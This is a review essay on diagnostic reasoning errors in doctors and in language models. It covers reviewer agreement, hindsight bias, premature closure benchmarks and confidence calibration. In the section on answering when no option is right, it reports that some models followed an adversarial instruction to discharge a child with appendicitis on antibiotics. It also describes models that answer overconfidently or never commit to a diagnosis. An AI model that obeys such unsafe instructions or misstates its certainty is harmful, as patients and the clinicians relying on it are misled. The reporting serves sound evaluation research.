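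The team counted notes scoring 6 or more as high-quality, and 53% of the notes did. But they based this threshold on their own views of acceptable scores and failure rates and on the trainees' scores, not on data about diagnoses. They had too few trainees to test whether the score was related to any other measure. *Artificial intelligence based assessment of clinical reasoning documentation*, a later study of residents' admission notes, still treats the link between better documentation and fewer diagnostic errors as a hypothesis.

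*Empirical comparison of three assessment instruments of clinical reasoning capability* compared several scores for medical students' written notes with a 72-question test of how well the students interpreted clinical findings. None of the note scores correlated significantly with the test. R-IDEA was not among them, and a non-significant correlation is weak evidence that no relationship exists. Still, using R-IDEA to detect errors rests on an untested assumption. This matters more now that researchers increasingly use R-IDEA to grade language models, according to *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*.

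### Do reviewers agree on what went wrong?

Reviewers of diagnostic errors usually judge whether the reasoning was faulty, not just whether a note contains certain elements. In *Relating Faults in Diagnostic Reasoning With Diagnostic Errors and Patient Harm* (Zwaan, Thijs and colleagues, 2012), four recently retired internists did this for 247 patients with shortness of breath in five Dutch hospitals. The internists had helped to write down the steps of a good diagnostic process for this symptom, and they looked for where the patients' doctors had fallen short of it, such as by not ordering a test for a possible blood clot.

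Two reviewers independently read each of 25 of the records. They agreed on whether there was any fault in 76% of them, which sounds respectable, but the kappa was only 0.28. The formula for kappa is:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose that two reviewers each find a fault in 20 of 25 records. If they had picked those records at random, they would both say "fault" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both say "no fault" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so chance agreement is 68%. If they actually agree on 19 records, or 76%, kappa is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25, which means they achieved a quarter of the possible improvement over chance. If they had each found faults in half the records, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 76% agreement would give a kappa of 0.52.

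The kappa of 0.28 is based on only 25 records and is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.76. The reviewers' kappa for whether the diagnosis was right was higher, at 0.51, but is also uncertain.

Missing information in the records also misled the reviewers. The researchers interviewed the treating doctors and classified the causes of 476 faults. They attributed 56 of these to problems in the record, where typically the doctor said they had done the test or examination but had not written it down. Other interviews are consistent with Nisbett and Wilson's argument that people have limited access to their own reasoning. One doctor had focused on heart failure and overlooked chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), which was listed in the patient's history. When asked about it, the doctor said, "I don't know why COPD was not considered."

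### How knowing the outcome changes the verdict

Naming a cognitive bias is harder than spotting a missing test, because the reviewer has to infer what the doctor was thinking. *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?* (Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues, 2017) tested how well doctors can identify such biases. The participants were generalist doctors recruited from the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, who should know more about these biases than most doctors. Of 71 eligible doctors, 37 took part, according to co-author Sherbino's blog post, *#KeyLIMEPodcast 109*.

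Each participant read eight ambiguous accounts of a doctor working through a case and used a checklist to mark the biases they saw. The outcome implied that the doctor's diagnosis was right in half of the cases and wrong in the other half.

The participants showed a large hindsight bias. They named an average of 1.75 biases per case when the diagnosis seemed right and 3.45 when it seemed wrong. They also named individual biases 73% to 125% more often when the diagnosis seemed wrong.

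The participants also disagreed about which biases were present. Kappa for individual biases ranged from 0.000 to 0.044, so agreement was almost no better than chance. One doctor ticking "anchoring" did little to predict whether a colleague reading the same case would tick it too.

The study's cases were deliberately ambiguous, and clearer ones would presumably produce more agreement. Norman and three of his co-authors on the study also wrote *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning* (2016), which takes the knowledge side in the dispute over bias and knowledge. But it's hard to see how their views could have produced such low agreement among the participants, unless the researchers chose unusually unclear cases.

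*Using case vignettes*, a study of acute care, also found that a case's outcome affects how doctors judge it in retrospect. It suggests that the effect may be stronger in real investigations, because reviewers have a longer record in which to look for confirmation of a bad outcome, such as small ECG changes that were not specific at the time. The chest-pain case included such changes, and a reviewer who knows that the man died will find it hard to judge how much they should have worried his doctors.

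Hospitals nevertheless teach doctors to label biases in cases that went wrong. In *A Resident Morbidity and Mortality Conference Curriculum*, 24 residents each presented a case and identified the biases in it. They all found at least one and averaged 3.7 per case, most commonly anchoring. The paper presents this as a success. But Zwaan's participants named a similar number, 3.45 on average, when the outcome was bad, and they could not agree on which biases they were seeing. The two groups used different lists and cases, so the match may be a coincidence, but the residents had no cases that went well for comparison.

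### What goes missing when researchers read only the errors

The review of patients with shortness of breath is unusually valuable because the internists read every record, including those without a diagnostic error.

| | Diagnostic error | No diagnostic error |
|---|---|---|
| At least one fault in the reasoning | 28 | 135 |
| No fault | 6 | 78 |
| Total | 34 | 213 |

The researchers found faulty reasoning in the records of 28 of the 34 patients with a diagnostic error (82%), but also in 63% of those without one. The 82% alone therefore doesn't show that faulty reasoning caused most of the errors. An auditor who flagged every record with a fault would have flagged 163, of which 135 contained no diagnostic error.

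The diagnosis was still wrong more often in records with a fault (17%) than in those without (7%). The number of faults may be more useful than their presence, since records with a wrong diagnosis averaged 4.7 faults and the others 1.9. Both patterns meet the definition of a failure signature, but the presence of a fault is a weak one.

Hindsight could explain part of even this difference. The internists could see how each case had turned out, and in the vignette study, a bad outcome alone nearly doubled the number of biases doctors named. Zwaan and colleagues argue that hindsight had little effect on the record review, because most of the cases with faults had ended well. This shows that the reviewers were willing to criticise successful cases, but they may still have been stricter with cases that ended badly. A better defence of their judgements is that they followed an agreed list of steps,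 and that 553 of the 565 faults stood after the researchers compared them with the treating doctors' explanations.

Even a fair comparison wouldn't show that the faults caused the errors. A patient with several illnesses gives the doctor more steps to miss and is also harder to diagnose, so faults and errors would occur together even if correcting the faults wouldn't prevent the errors. To establish a cause, researchers have to change one thing and see whether the diagnoses change, as Al Essa's team did with distracting findings.

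## Do language models settle on a diagnosis too early?

Language models are much easier to experiment on than doctors. A researcher can give a model the same case many times, reveal the case one finding at a time, or change the opening complaint. Several teams have used such experiments to look for premature closure, and most report finding it. But they use the term for different things, and only some of their tests can show whether a model stopped considering alternatives before the evidence justified it.

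### Answering when no option is right

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) deleted the correct option from half of 500 questions from MedQA, a collection based on US medical licensing exams. Five models could choose one of the four remaining options or abstain. They chose a wrong option in 55% to 81% of the altered questions. On AfriMed-QA, a similar collection from African medical schools, the range was 53% to 82%.

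The method builds on *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which replaced the correct option with "none of the other answers". In that study, a model that noticed the problem could still select this option, but in the newer study it had to decline to answer.

Handler and colleagues measured failure to abstain, though they call these answers premature closure. The model can't have abandoned a search, because the question contains all the information it will get.

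The team also tested the models on open-ended questions. They used 861 conversations from HealthBench, a set of health questions with scoring criteria written by physicians, and 191 queries that physicians wrote to provoke unsafe answers. The table shows how often each model gave an inappropriate answer, with the rate under a more cautious prompt in brackets.

| Model | MedQA, correct option removed | HealthBench | Adversarial queries |
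|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% (42%) | 21% (16%) | 74% (54%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% (65%) | 25% (19%) | 59% (51%) |
| Grok 3 | 75% (29%) | 24% (16%) | 90% (76%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% (48%) | 34% (28%) | 77% (62%) |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% (53%) | 45% (38%) | 91% (82%) |

GPT-5.4 was the main judge of the open-ended answers and also had the lowest rate on HealthBench. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, agreed with it fairly well (kappa 0.685) but was also one of the tested models.

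The HealthBench average combines very different results for two kinds of question that lacked important context. The models failed 73% to 96% of the time when nothing suggested danger, but only 5% to 36% of the time when the problem might be urgent. Handler and colleagues conclude that models respond to signs of danger but often fail to detect missing information. That would be worrying, since doctors' errors also often occur in cases that seem routine. But the judges applied different standards to the two groups. A model passed a low-risk question by asking for clarification and an urgent one by telling the patient to get care, so the gap may only mean that models recommend care more readily than they ask questions.

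Two of the team's examples show that their measure is very different from premature closure in doctors. In one, a patient asked about recurrent hand tremors, and Grok 3 gave a detailed differential diagnosis with some interim advice. The team calls this premature closure because, in their view, the model should have put a proper evaluation first, but the model had listed many possible causes without settling on one.

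In the other, the models received a query describing a five-year-old with clear signs of appendicitis, with an instruction to write notes discharging the child with oral antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 followed this dangerous instruction, sometimes while correctly naming appendicitis as the leading diagnosis.

The cautious prompt told models to abstain from a multiple-choice question unless they were highly confident that one option was clearly correct. It cut the average failure rate on both sets of exam questions from about 70% to 48%. Four of the models lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on the intact questions. Grok 3 improved the most on the altered questions but became less accurate on the intact ones, so part of its improvement probably came from abstaining more often on all questions. A similar prompt reduced failures by 4 to 8 points on HealthBench and by 9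 to 20 points on the adversarial queries, where every model still failed more than half the time.

A better test would let the model respond to missing information. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) gives models incomplete patient records and three choices: diagnose, ask for more information, or hand the case to a clinician. The prompt doesn't reveal how much of the record is hidden. This design can distinguish a model that should have asked for more information from one that should have handed over the case.

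### Poor early lists and good final answers

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to a doctor's work by giving 21 models 29 cases in stages. The cases came from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models answered questions about the differential diagnosis first, and about tests, the final diagnosis and treatment later. Their failure rates on the differential often exceeded 80%. Once they had all the information, every model got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time, according to *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a summary from Mass General Brigham, the hospital system where many of the researchers work.

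Rao and colleagues infer that models "collapse prematurely onto single answers", whereas clinicians preserve uncertainty. The results don't establish this, mainly because of the scoring. The questions asked models to select all the options that applied, and a model got full credit only if it included every correct option and no incorrect one. Suppose a question lists ten conditions and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of a perfect answer is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, so it fails about 80% of the time. A model has far fewer chances to make a mistake on a question with a single correct diagnosis.

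The paper also reports an accuracy score that appears to give credit for partly correct answers. In the team's regression, this score was about 21 percentage points lower for differential diagnosis questions than for final diagnosis questions. The weakness is real but much smaller than the failure rates suggest.

The failure rate also combines opposite errors. A model fails if it leaves out a dangerous condition, as premature closure would predict, or if it includes one condition too many. If the models had settled on a wrong diagnosis at the first stage, many should have stuck to it. Their good final answers suggest that they mostly didn't, although the researchers helped by giving them the next findings whatever they had answered. No doctors took the test, so it can't show that clinicians would have written better lists.

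### Do early answers stick?

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models settle on a diagnosis too early using MINT, a benchmark (a standard set of test cases) described in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*. They split 1,035 cases into pieces and showed 11 models one piece at a time. The models saw the question and answer options first and were told to wait until they had enough information before answering. After each piece, a model could wait, answer, or change an earlier answer.

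More than 55% of answers came in the first two turns, but the team divided the same cases into 4, 8, 12 or 16 turns, so how early that is depends on the version of the test. The change in accuracy is more informative. On the MedQA cases, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 76.5% for first answers to 94.8% for final answers. It did about equally well when it received the whole case at once (95.5%) or saw the question only at the end (95.0%), so answering early barely reduced the accuracy of its final answers.

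| Model (MedQA cases) | First answer right | Final answer right | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 93.2% | 6.2% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 76.5% | 94.8% | 20.0% | 1.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 61.4% | 88.8% | 30.9% | 3.5% |
| Med42-v2-70B | 38.5% | 68.3% | 34.2% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.2% | 29.8% | 9.6% | 16.0% |

GPT-5-mini's first answer was wrong in 23.5% of cases, but it later corrected about 85% of those mistakes. This is strong evidence against fixation, because a model that had stopped considering alternatives wouldn't switch to one so often. But when Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model, changed its answers, it introduced more errors than it corrected.

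The experiment makes correction easy. The alternatives remained available as answer options, new evidence kept arriving, and the model could revise its answer without penalty. In a clinic, the first answer may end the search, as it did for the man with chest pain whose doctors sent him home. A model that answers too soon could therefore do the same harm as a doctor who settles on a diagnosis too early, even if one more test result would have changed its answer.

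Some of the early answers don't look like diagnostic reasoning. Med42-v2-70B, a model specialised for medicine, answered 99.9% of cases after seeing only the question and the options, before it had any information about the patient. GPT-5-mini did this in 5.9% of cases. Answering without patient information differs from premature closure in doctors, who have usually found something persuasive before they settle on a diagnosis.

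Laboratory results can prompt a model to answer early. Fang and colleagues took 249 cases with laboratory findings and moved those findings to different points in a ten-turn conversation. GPT-5-mini gave its first answer at the turn when the results arrived in 75% of cases if that was turn 2, but in only 13.9% if it was turn 5. Answering then can be reasonable for illnesses such as blood and hormone diseases, where laboratory results may largely settle the diagnosis. But early results also prompted answers for diseases where they matter less, such as skin conditions, and those answers were wrong more often.

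### Answering before the evidence is sufficient

A good test of premature closure has to specify when the evidence becomes sufficient. MINT doesn't, but a newer benchmark, MedEVM, tries to. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) turned 1,050 published case reports into sequences of about 26 findings each, with ten possible diagnoses per case. They marked the first point in each sequence at which the findings ruled out all nine wrong diagnoses. After each finding, a model either waited or submitted a diagnosis, and submitting ended the case.

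All nine models in the main experiment often submitted before that point. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 24.6% of cases and Qwen3-8B in 99.1%. Letting the models reason first raised the rate of early submission to between 94.1% and 99.7% in the seven models tested this way. For example, Qwen3.8-27B's rate rose from 36.6% to 94.1%, and its accuracy on the cases it answered fell from 72.9% to 36.8%.

The standard is strict, because doctors often accept a likely diagnosis and start treating it without having ruled out nine others. Three AI models set the cut-off points, and people checked only some of them. Each cut-off was meant to mark where the evidence separates the known correct diagnosis from the rest. Knowing the answer can make a finding look decisive, which would tend to put the cut-off too early. If that happened, even more of the submissions were premature.

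The models' errors are a better reason to take the result seriously, because the early answers would have been right if the diagnosis had already been obvious. Feng and colleagues blocked every early submission and made the model wait until the cut-off. This raised accuracy by 29.6 to 48.4 percentage points in the cases where a model had originally answered too soon. The models could often use the decisive findings once they had them, so missing knowledge doesn't explain most of these errors.

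It is less clear whether the models had stopped considering other diagnoses. Qwen3-8B's early submissions were right about 11% of the time, close to the 10% expected from random guessing among ten options. Like Med42 in the MINT experiment, it seems to have answered because it was asked a question, without having settled on a likely diagnosis.

*When to Stop Asking* (2026) proposes that models may answer too early or too late because they count the relevant facts they have instead of checking whether those facts settle the matter. The study tests this with 1,080 pairs of cases based on clinical scoring systems. One patient may already have enough points to count as high-risk with half of the items unknown, while another's category may still depend on a single missing item. A model that counts facts will ask needless questions about the first patient and decide too early about the second.

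### Which evidence does the model look for?

MINT and MedEVM give the model the next finding regardless of what it does. Doctors have to decide what to ask, and a doctor who has settled on reflux may never ask the question that would reveal a heart attack. An experiment that tests models for this error has to record which evidence they seek.

Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *CLIMB*, had six models interview simulated patients who could have up to four diseases at once. Each model could ask 20 questions and was told not to stop investigating after finding one likely diagnosis. No model named exactly the right set of diseases in more than 10% of the interviews.

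One experiment tested GPT-5.6 on 195 invented patients who each had two equally severe diseases. GPT-5.6 interviewed every patient twice. One interview opened with three findings from the first disease, and the other with three from the second. GPT-5.6 named the disease whose findings came first 65% of the time and the other disease 32% of the time. Each disease came first in one of the two interviews, so the difference can't be due to one of them being easier to recognise.

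This alone doesn't show bias, because the model began with three findings for one disease and none that pointed specifically to the other. Even an ideal interviewer would have started out favoring the first disease. Whether the model was biased depends on whether its later questions tested the second disease fairly.

Kesmen and colleagues looked at 216 more ordinary interviews, each conducted by one of four other models and opening with a single complaint. After each question, they gave the transcript so far to a fresh copy of the model and asked which diagnoses the evidence supported. The fresh copy had no access to the interviewer's working diagnosis, so its answer depended only on the evidence collected. At the start, it named the opening disease 8 percentage points more often than an equally severe second disease. By the time the interviewer stopped, the gap was 16 points. The second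 disease never appeared before that point in 46% of interviews, compared with 31% for the opening disease.

The team concludes that the models' questions follow the opening diagnosis. Of the results in these experiments, this is the closest to the human pattern, because it suggests that an early idea shapes which evidence the model collects. It isn't conclusive, because the 95% confidence interval for the final gap runs from 2 to 29 points, so the gap may not have widened at all. The fresh copy is also the same model as the interviewer. If that model is bad at recognising a second disease in a transcript, the gap could grow even with well-chosen questions.

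A second experiment supports the idea that the questions are part of the problem. GPT-5.6 diagnosed respiratory diseases by choosing from a fixed menu of 49 questions, and the team compared it with a decision tree, a simple program that always asks the question that most narrows the remaining possibilities. For patients with two diseases, each of the tree's questions yielded about 0.53 bits of information and each of GPT-5.6's about 0.26. (One bit is enough to halve a set of equally likely possibilities.) When a second disease changed a patient's answers, the tree changed its line of questioning more than GPT-5.6 did. The tree had the advantage of learning from thousands of patients produced by the same generator, so its results show what was possible but aren't a fair comparison.

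GPT-5.6 didn't stop early in this experiment. It used all 20 questions in 334 of 336 interviews, while the tree needed fewer than eight on average for patients with two diseases. In free conversation, GPT-5.6 stopped sooner, typically after seven questions, but forcing it to continue mostly added wrong diagnoses. Extra evidence helped models a lot in MINT and MedEVM, where the researchers supplied it, but didn't help here, where the model had to choose what to ask.

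The label "premature closure" therefore fits CLIMB only loosely. The paper uses the term "anchoring", but its patients did have the disease first suspected, so later information didn't contradict it. Asking mostly about the disease already suspected is closer to confirmation bias. Poor questioning doesn't fully explain the errors, because even when GPT-5.6 received the full records of patients with two respiratory diseases, it named exactly the right pair only 26% of the time. A simple statistical classifier trained on similar patients did so 79% of the time.

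Researchers could detect this kind of questioning automatically. *MTDiag* (Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient with a three-week headache caused by giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can lead to blindness. One examiner asks about a tender scalp, jaw pain and changes in vision, and makes the correct diagnosis. Another asks only about stress, screen time, hydration and family history, and diagnoses a tension headache. A program that matches each question to the diseases it bears on would find that none of the second examiner's questions concerned arteritis. The dialogues are illustrations, not test results, but the method is useful for auditors because it relies on what the model asked rather than on its account of its reasoning.

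Gathering evidence was also a weak point in two other interactive tests. Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, gave 32 models 20 complex cases of blood cancer in three rounds, and the models had to request each test result. They obtained about 57% of the available information in the first two rounds but only 26% in the third, often leaving genetic results unread. Models that gathered more information were more accurate overall (a correlation of 0.69), but this might be because stronger models are better at both gathering information and diagnosing. *Hx2Dx* (2026) separates gathering evidence from interpreting it, and attributes most of the accuracy that models lose in conversation to poor gathering.

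None of these experiments gave doctors the same task, so the results show that models search poorly compared with what was possible, but not that they search worse than people. A doctor might also miss many of CLIMB's second diseases, and an interviewer who hears about a cough will naturally ask more about it.

### Do newer models still answer too early?

The teams led by Handler, Rao and Fang tested models that have all been replaced by newer ones, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5-mini. The later experiments used some more recent models, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, but OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger ones. The exact percentages are therefore weak evidence of how today's best models perform.

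Stronger models seem to hold on to early mistakes less. In the blood cancer cases, 66% of initial diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right still weren't fully right in the last round. Braitsch and colleagues call this anchoring, but the last round also required a more precise diagnosis, so a model could update sensibly and still not be fully right. The differences between models are more informative. Claude Opus 4.5 recovered from all six of its initial errors and Claude Opus 4.6 from seven of eight, while Qwen3 Next 80B recovered from one of 14. The numbers are small, but with differences this large, it would be hard to attribute the habit to language models in general.

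Stronger models can also make the opposite error and fail to commit to a diagnosis. In MedEVM, Claude Opus 4.8 submitted a diagnosis too early in only 11.3% of cases, but in 59.8% it never submitted one. Its accuracy was 34.2%, because the test counts a missing answer as an error. Feng and colleagues then added a system that looks up how to tell similar diseases apart and checks the evidence for each proposed diagnosis. Claude's accuracy rose to 85.3%, but its rate of early answers barely changed, so most of the improvement seems to have come from getting it to submit a diagnosis.

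## Are language models overconfident in their diagnoses?

A model that answers too early does less harm if it signals that it is unsure, because a doctor can then order another test or review the case herself. This only works if the model is less confident when it is wrong. Most researchers who have measured this conclude that models are overconfident, but their estimates of how much depend on how they obtained the model's confidence and which statistic they used.

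### Three ways to obtain a model's confidence

The simplest way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask it for a number, usually from 0 to 100, along with its answer. This works with any chatbot, but the number is also generated text and may not reflect the process that produced the answer.

Token probabilities are less visible to users. Before choosing each small piece of text, called a token, a model computes a probability for every possible token. If it answers a multiple-choice question with "B", researchers can look up the probability it gave to "B". A diagnosis in free text is harder to assess, because the model splits the probability between synonyms such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction".

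Researchers can also give a model the same case several times and measure how often its answers agree. Models usually choose tokens partly at random, so a model might answer "reflux" in all five runs of one case and in only three of five runs of another. This method doesn't require access to the model's internals, but five runs take about five times as much computation as one.

### Calibration error, the Brier score and AUROC

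Suppose a model diagnoses 100 cases, gives a confidence of 90% each time and gets 70 right. It is overconfident by 20 percentage points, and its confidence doesn't help identify the 30 wrong answers. A statistic that detects one of these faults can miss the other.

Expected calibration error measures the first. Researchers group the answers by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps:

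calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in group × |accuracy − confidence|)

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a score of 1 means that confidence separates them perfectly.

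The Brier score mixes the two. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and a model that always gives 50% confidence scores 0.25.

The table compares three imaginary models that each get 70 of 100 cases right.

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
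| 90% on every case | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 70% on every case | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 95% when right, 85% when wrong | 0.29 | 0.22 | 1 |

The model in the second row is perfectly calibrated, but a doctor can't use its confidence to decide which cases to check. The model in the third row has the largest calibration error but would be the most useful, because a doctor who knew that its errors all fell below 90% confidence could catch them by checking every answer below that level.

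### What models state when asked

*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 655 exam questions from five specialties, each worded in three ways. The models had to divide 100 percentage points of confidence among the four options. The paper reports that average confidence differed by only 0.6 to 5.4 points between right and wrong answers, although its table shows a difference of 5.9 points for Llama-3-70B. Four models were slightly more confident when they were wrong.

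GPT-4o's confidence ratings averaged 64.4% when it was right and 59.0% when it was wrong. The standard deviation within each group was about 15 points, so the two groups overlapped heavily. If the ratings in each group were roughly normally distributed, the AUROC would be about 0.6.

Naderi, Safavi-Naini and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Reported Confidence of Large Language Models in Gastroenterology*, found almost the same value for GPT-4o, 0.604, with a different exam. They tested 48 models, including several compressed versions, on 300 board-style questions and asked for a single confidence rating from 0 to 10. Average accuracy ranged from about 30% to 82%, but average confidence only from 8.0 to 9.6. The highest AUROC was 0.626. In the six models the team examined more closely, accuracy fell as the questions got harder, but confidence stayed about the same.

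Several models took part in both studies, which makes it possible to see how much the form of the question matters.

| Model | Accuracy, confidence divided among options | Average confidence | Accuracy, single rating | Average confidence (rating × 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 63% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74% | 70% | 74% | 86% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 72% | 69% | 70% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 66% | 84% | 67% | 90% |

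GPT-4o was equally accurate in both studies, but it was underconfident by 11 points in one and overconfident by 15 in the other. The exams were different, so the comparison isn't exact, but having to divide 100% among four options probably lowers a model's confidence in its chosen answer, because it has to assign a probability to each alternative too. Naderi and colleagues also admit that their prompt, which told models to imitate an expert, may have encouraged overconfidence. Whether GPT-4o counts as overconfident therefore depends partly on how researchers ask for its confidence. In both studies, its confidence was similarly poor at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

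The gastroenterology study also shows that a model can score well on calibration even if its confidence barely distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. OpenAI's o1-preview had the best calibration error (0.100) and Brier score (0.157), but its AUROC was only 0.576. It answered 81.6% of questions correctly, and stating 81.6% confidence on every question would have given a better Brier score of 0.150. Its calibration looked good mainly because its accuracy was close to the high confidence that nearly all the models expressed.

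The same effect complicates results on newer models. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,000 questions from MedMCQA, a collection based on Indian medical exams. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a calibration error of 0.060 and GPT-5 of 0.063, while GPT-4o had 0.127. Each figure is an average of errors computed separately for each specialty, with 100 questions per specialty. With so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated model would typically show an error of 0.02 or more by chance, so the two best models may be quite close to perfect on this measure. But they were right around 90% of the time, and calibration error doesn't measure whether they were less confident on the questions they got wrong.

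Calibration also varied by subject, which the averages don't show. Calibration error across the six models was 0.041 for skin disease and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were systematically overconfident. A hospital that checked a model's calibration only on dermatology questions would get a misleading estimate of its calibration in other subjects.

Exam questions are a limited test of diagnosis because the correct answer is always among the options. In *DDX-TRACE* (2026), models that can read medical images instead write their own differential diagnosis and divide probability among four conditions. The probabilities from Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro best matched the acceptable diagnoses. Several openly available and medically specialised models did badly even when their list included a plausible diagnosis, because they gave too much probability to the wrong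 conditions.

### Token probabilities and repeated answers

A model's token probabilities can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones better than its stated confidence does. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in nine models on about 2,500 US medical licensing questions. The probability of the answer's letter did better than stated confidence in every model, with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.87 compared with 0.51 to 0.70.

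When the team split GPT-4o's answers at the best cut-off for stated confidence, 95% of the answers above it were right, compared with 79% of those below it. With token probability, the figures were 98% and 66%. A doctor who checked only the low-confidence answers would therefore miss fewer errors using token probability.

This method often can't be used. Bentegeac's team had to leave out Claude and Gemini because token probabilities weren't available for either at the time, and they generally aren't available for the traces of commercial reasoning models. Even if they were, the probability of the final answer might be less informative after a long trace, because a model that has just written a page of argument for reflux will probably give "reflux" a high probability whether or not the argument is sound.

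Agreement across repeated runs was even better at separating correct from incorrect diagnoses in the test closest to hospital work. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* (Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that questions a simulated patient, orders tests and then makes a diagnosis. The researchers ran it five times on each of 551 cases from real hospital records. Agreement between the five diagnoses had an AUROC of 0.860, compared with 0.747 for token probability. In the half of cases with the closest agreement, three of 272 diagnoses were wrong, compared with 49 in the other half.

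The team then withheld the patient's initial history, so that the simulated patient could give unreliable answers. Accuracy fell from 90.6% to 70.2%. Agreement also fell sharply, as a useful warning signal should, but token probability hardly changed. For pneumonia, token probability rose as accuracy fell.

Agreement between repeated answers can't catch an error that the model makes every time. On a harder set of published case reports, agreement had an AUROC of only 0.719. In one case of high blood calcium, the system repeatedly diagnosed multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, when the cause was an overactive parathyroid gland. Zhang and colleagues describe such errors as premature closure on a familiar explanation, although repeated wrong answers alone don't show that the system had stopped considering alternatives. Some of the other repeated "errors" were reasonable diagnoses that didn't match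 the official label.

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* also measured confidence through repeated answers, and found that o1, Gemini and DeepSeek models were overconfident on questions where their accuracy was low. Models can therefore show overconfidence by repeating the same wrong answer, as well as by giving too high a confidence score when asked.

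### Do hedging words reveal doubt?

An auditor who has only one reasoning trace could look for hedging words such as "maybe" and "not sure". In Zhang's hospital cases, hedging in the trace predicted errors fairly well (AUROC 0.792), and better than hedging in the final diagnosis did. But the model hedged only slightly more when the history was missing, and in pneumonia cases it hedged less. The original test had only 52 wrong diagnoses, so the exact figures are uncertain.

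Research outside medicine gives mixed results. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, tested seven reasoning models on difficult multiple-choice questions. They counted hedging words and also words that signal checking, such as "verify", and combined them:

ratio = hedging words / (checking words + 1)

A trace with six hedges and two checks has a ratio of 2, and one with no hedges has a ratio of 0. Traces with no hedges led to the right answer 96% of the time, compared with about 80% for all traces. Across the full range, the ratio had an AUROC of 0.751, about the same as stated confidence (0.745) and a common measure of agreement across ten runs (0.741). Combining the ratio with stated confidence raised the AUROC to 0.790.

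How often this helps depends on how often the model hedges. Just over half of the traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 contained no hedging, but only seven of the 775 from Gemini 2.5 Flash had none, and three of those seven led to wrong answers. Both companies provided only summaries of the traces, which may have left out some hedges.

*Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2025) found a much weaker relationship in DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The correlation between accuracy and the share of sentences with a hedge ranged from −0.04 to −0.24. The list of hedges included common words such as "should", "rather" and "mainly", which often express no doubt. More specific words such as "guess" and "stuck" were better signs of a wrong answer. Pandey's team built a separate word list for each model, which may partly explain why it found a stronger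 relationship.

Words like "possible" and "likely" are harder to interpret in medical traces because they are normal vocabulary in a differential diagnosis. Listing a heart attack as "possible" may just be convention, so an auditor would need to find out which words predict errors for a particular model and type of case.

Hedging in a model's final answer is a poor indicator that the answer is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five models 142 factual questions, most of them not medical, and left essential information out of one version of each. Three-quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge, and hedging distinguished wrong answers from right ones only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.56). The models hedged their wrong answers about as often when the question was complete as when it wasn't.

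Auditors also need to keep hedging out of their definition of an error. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, an audit of orthodontic advice, counted an error as serious only if it was stated without hedging, so serious errors naturally appeared far more often in unhedged answers. The researchers found no association between hedging and numerical errors, which were defined without reference to hedging, but they had only seven such errors.

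### How far should new evidence shift a diagnosis?

Script concordance testing, a method from medical education, measures how people respond to uncertain evidence. Each item describes a patient, proposes a diagnosis or a treatment, and adds a new finding. The respondent then rates how much the finding changes their view of the proposal, typically from −2 (much less likely) through 0 (no change) to +2 (much more likely).

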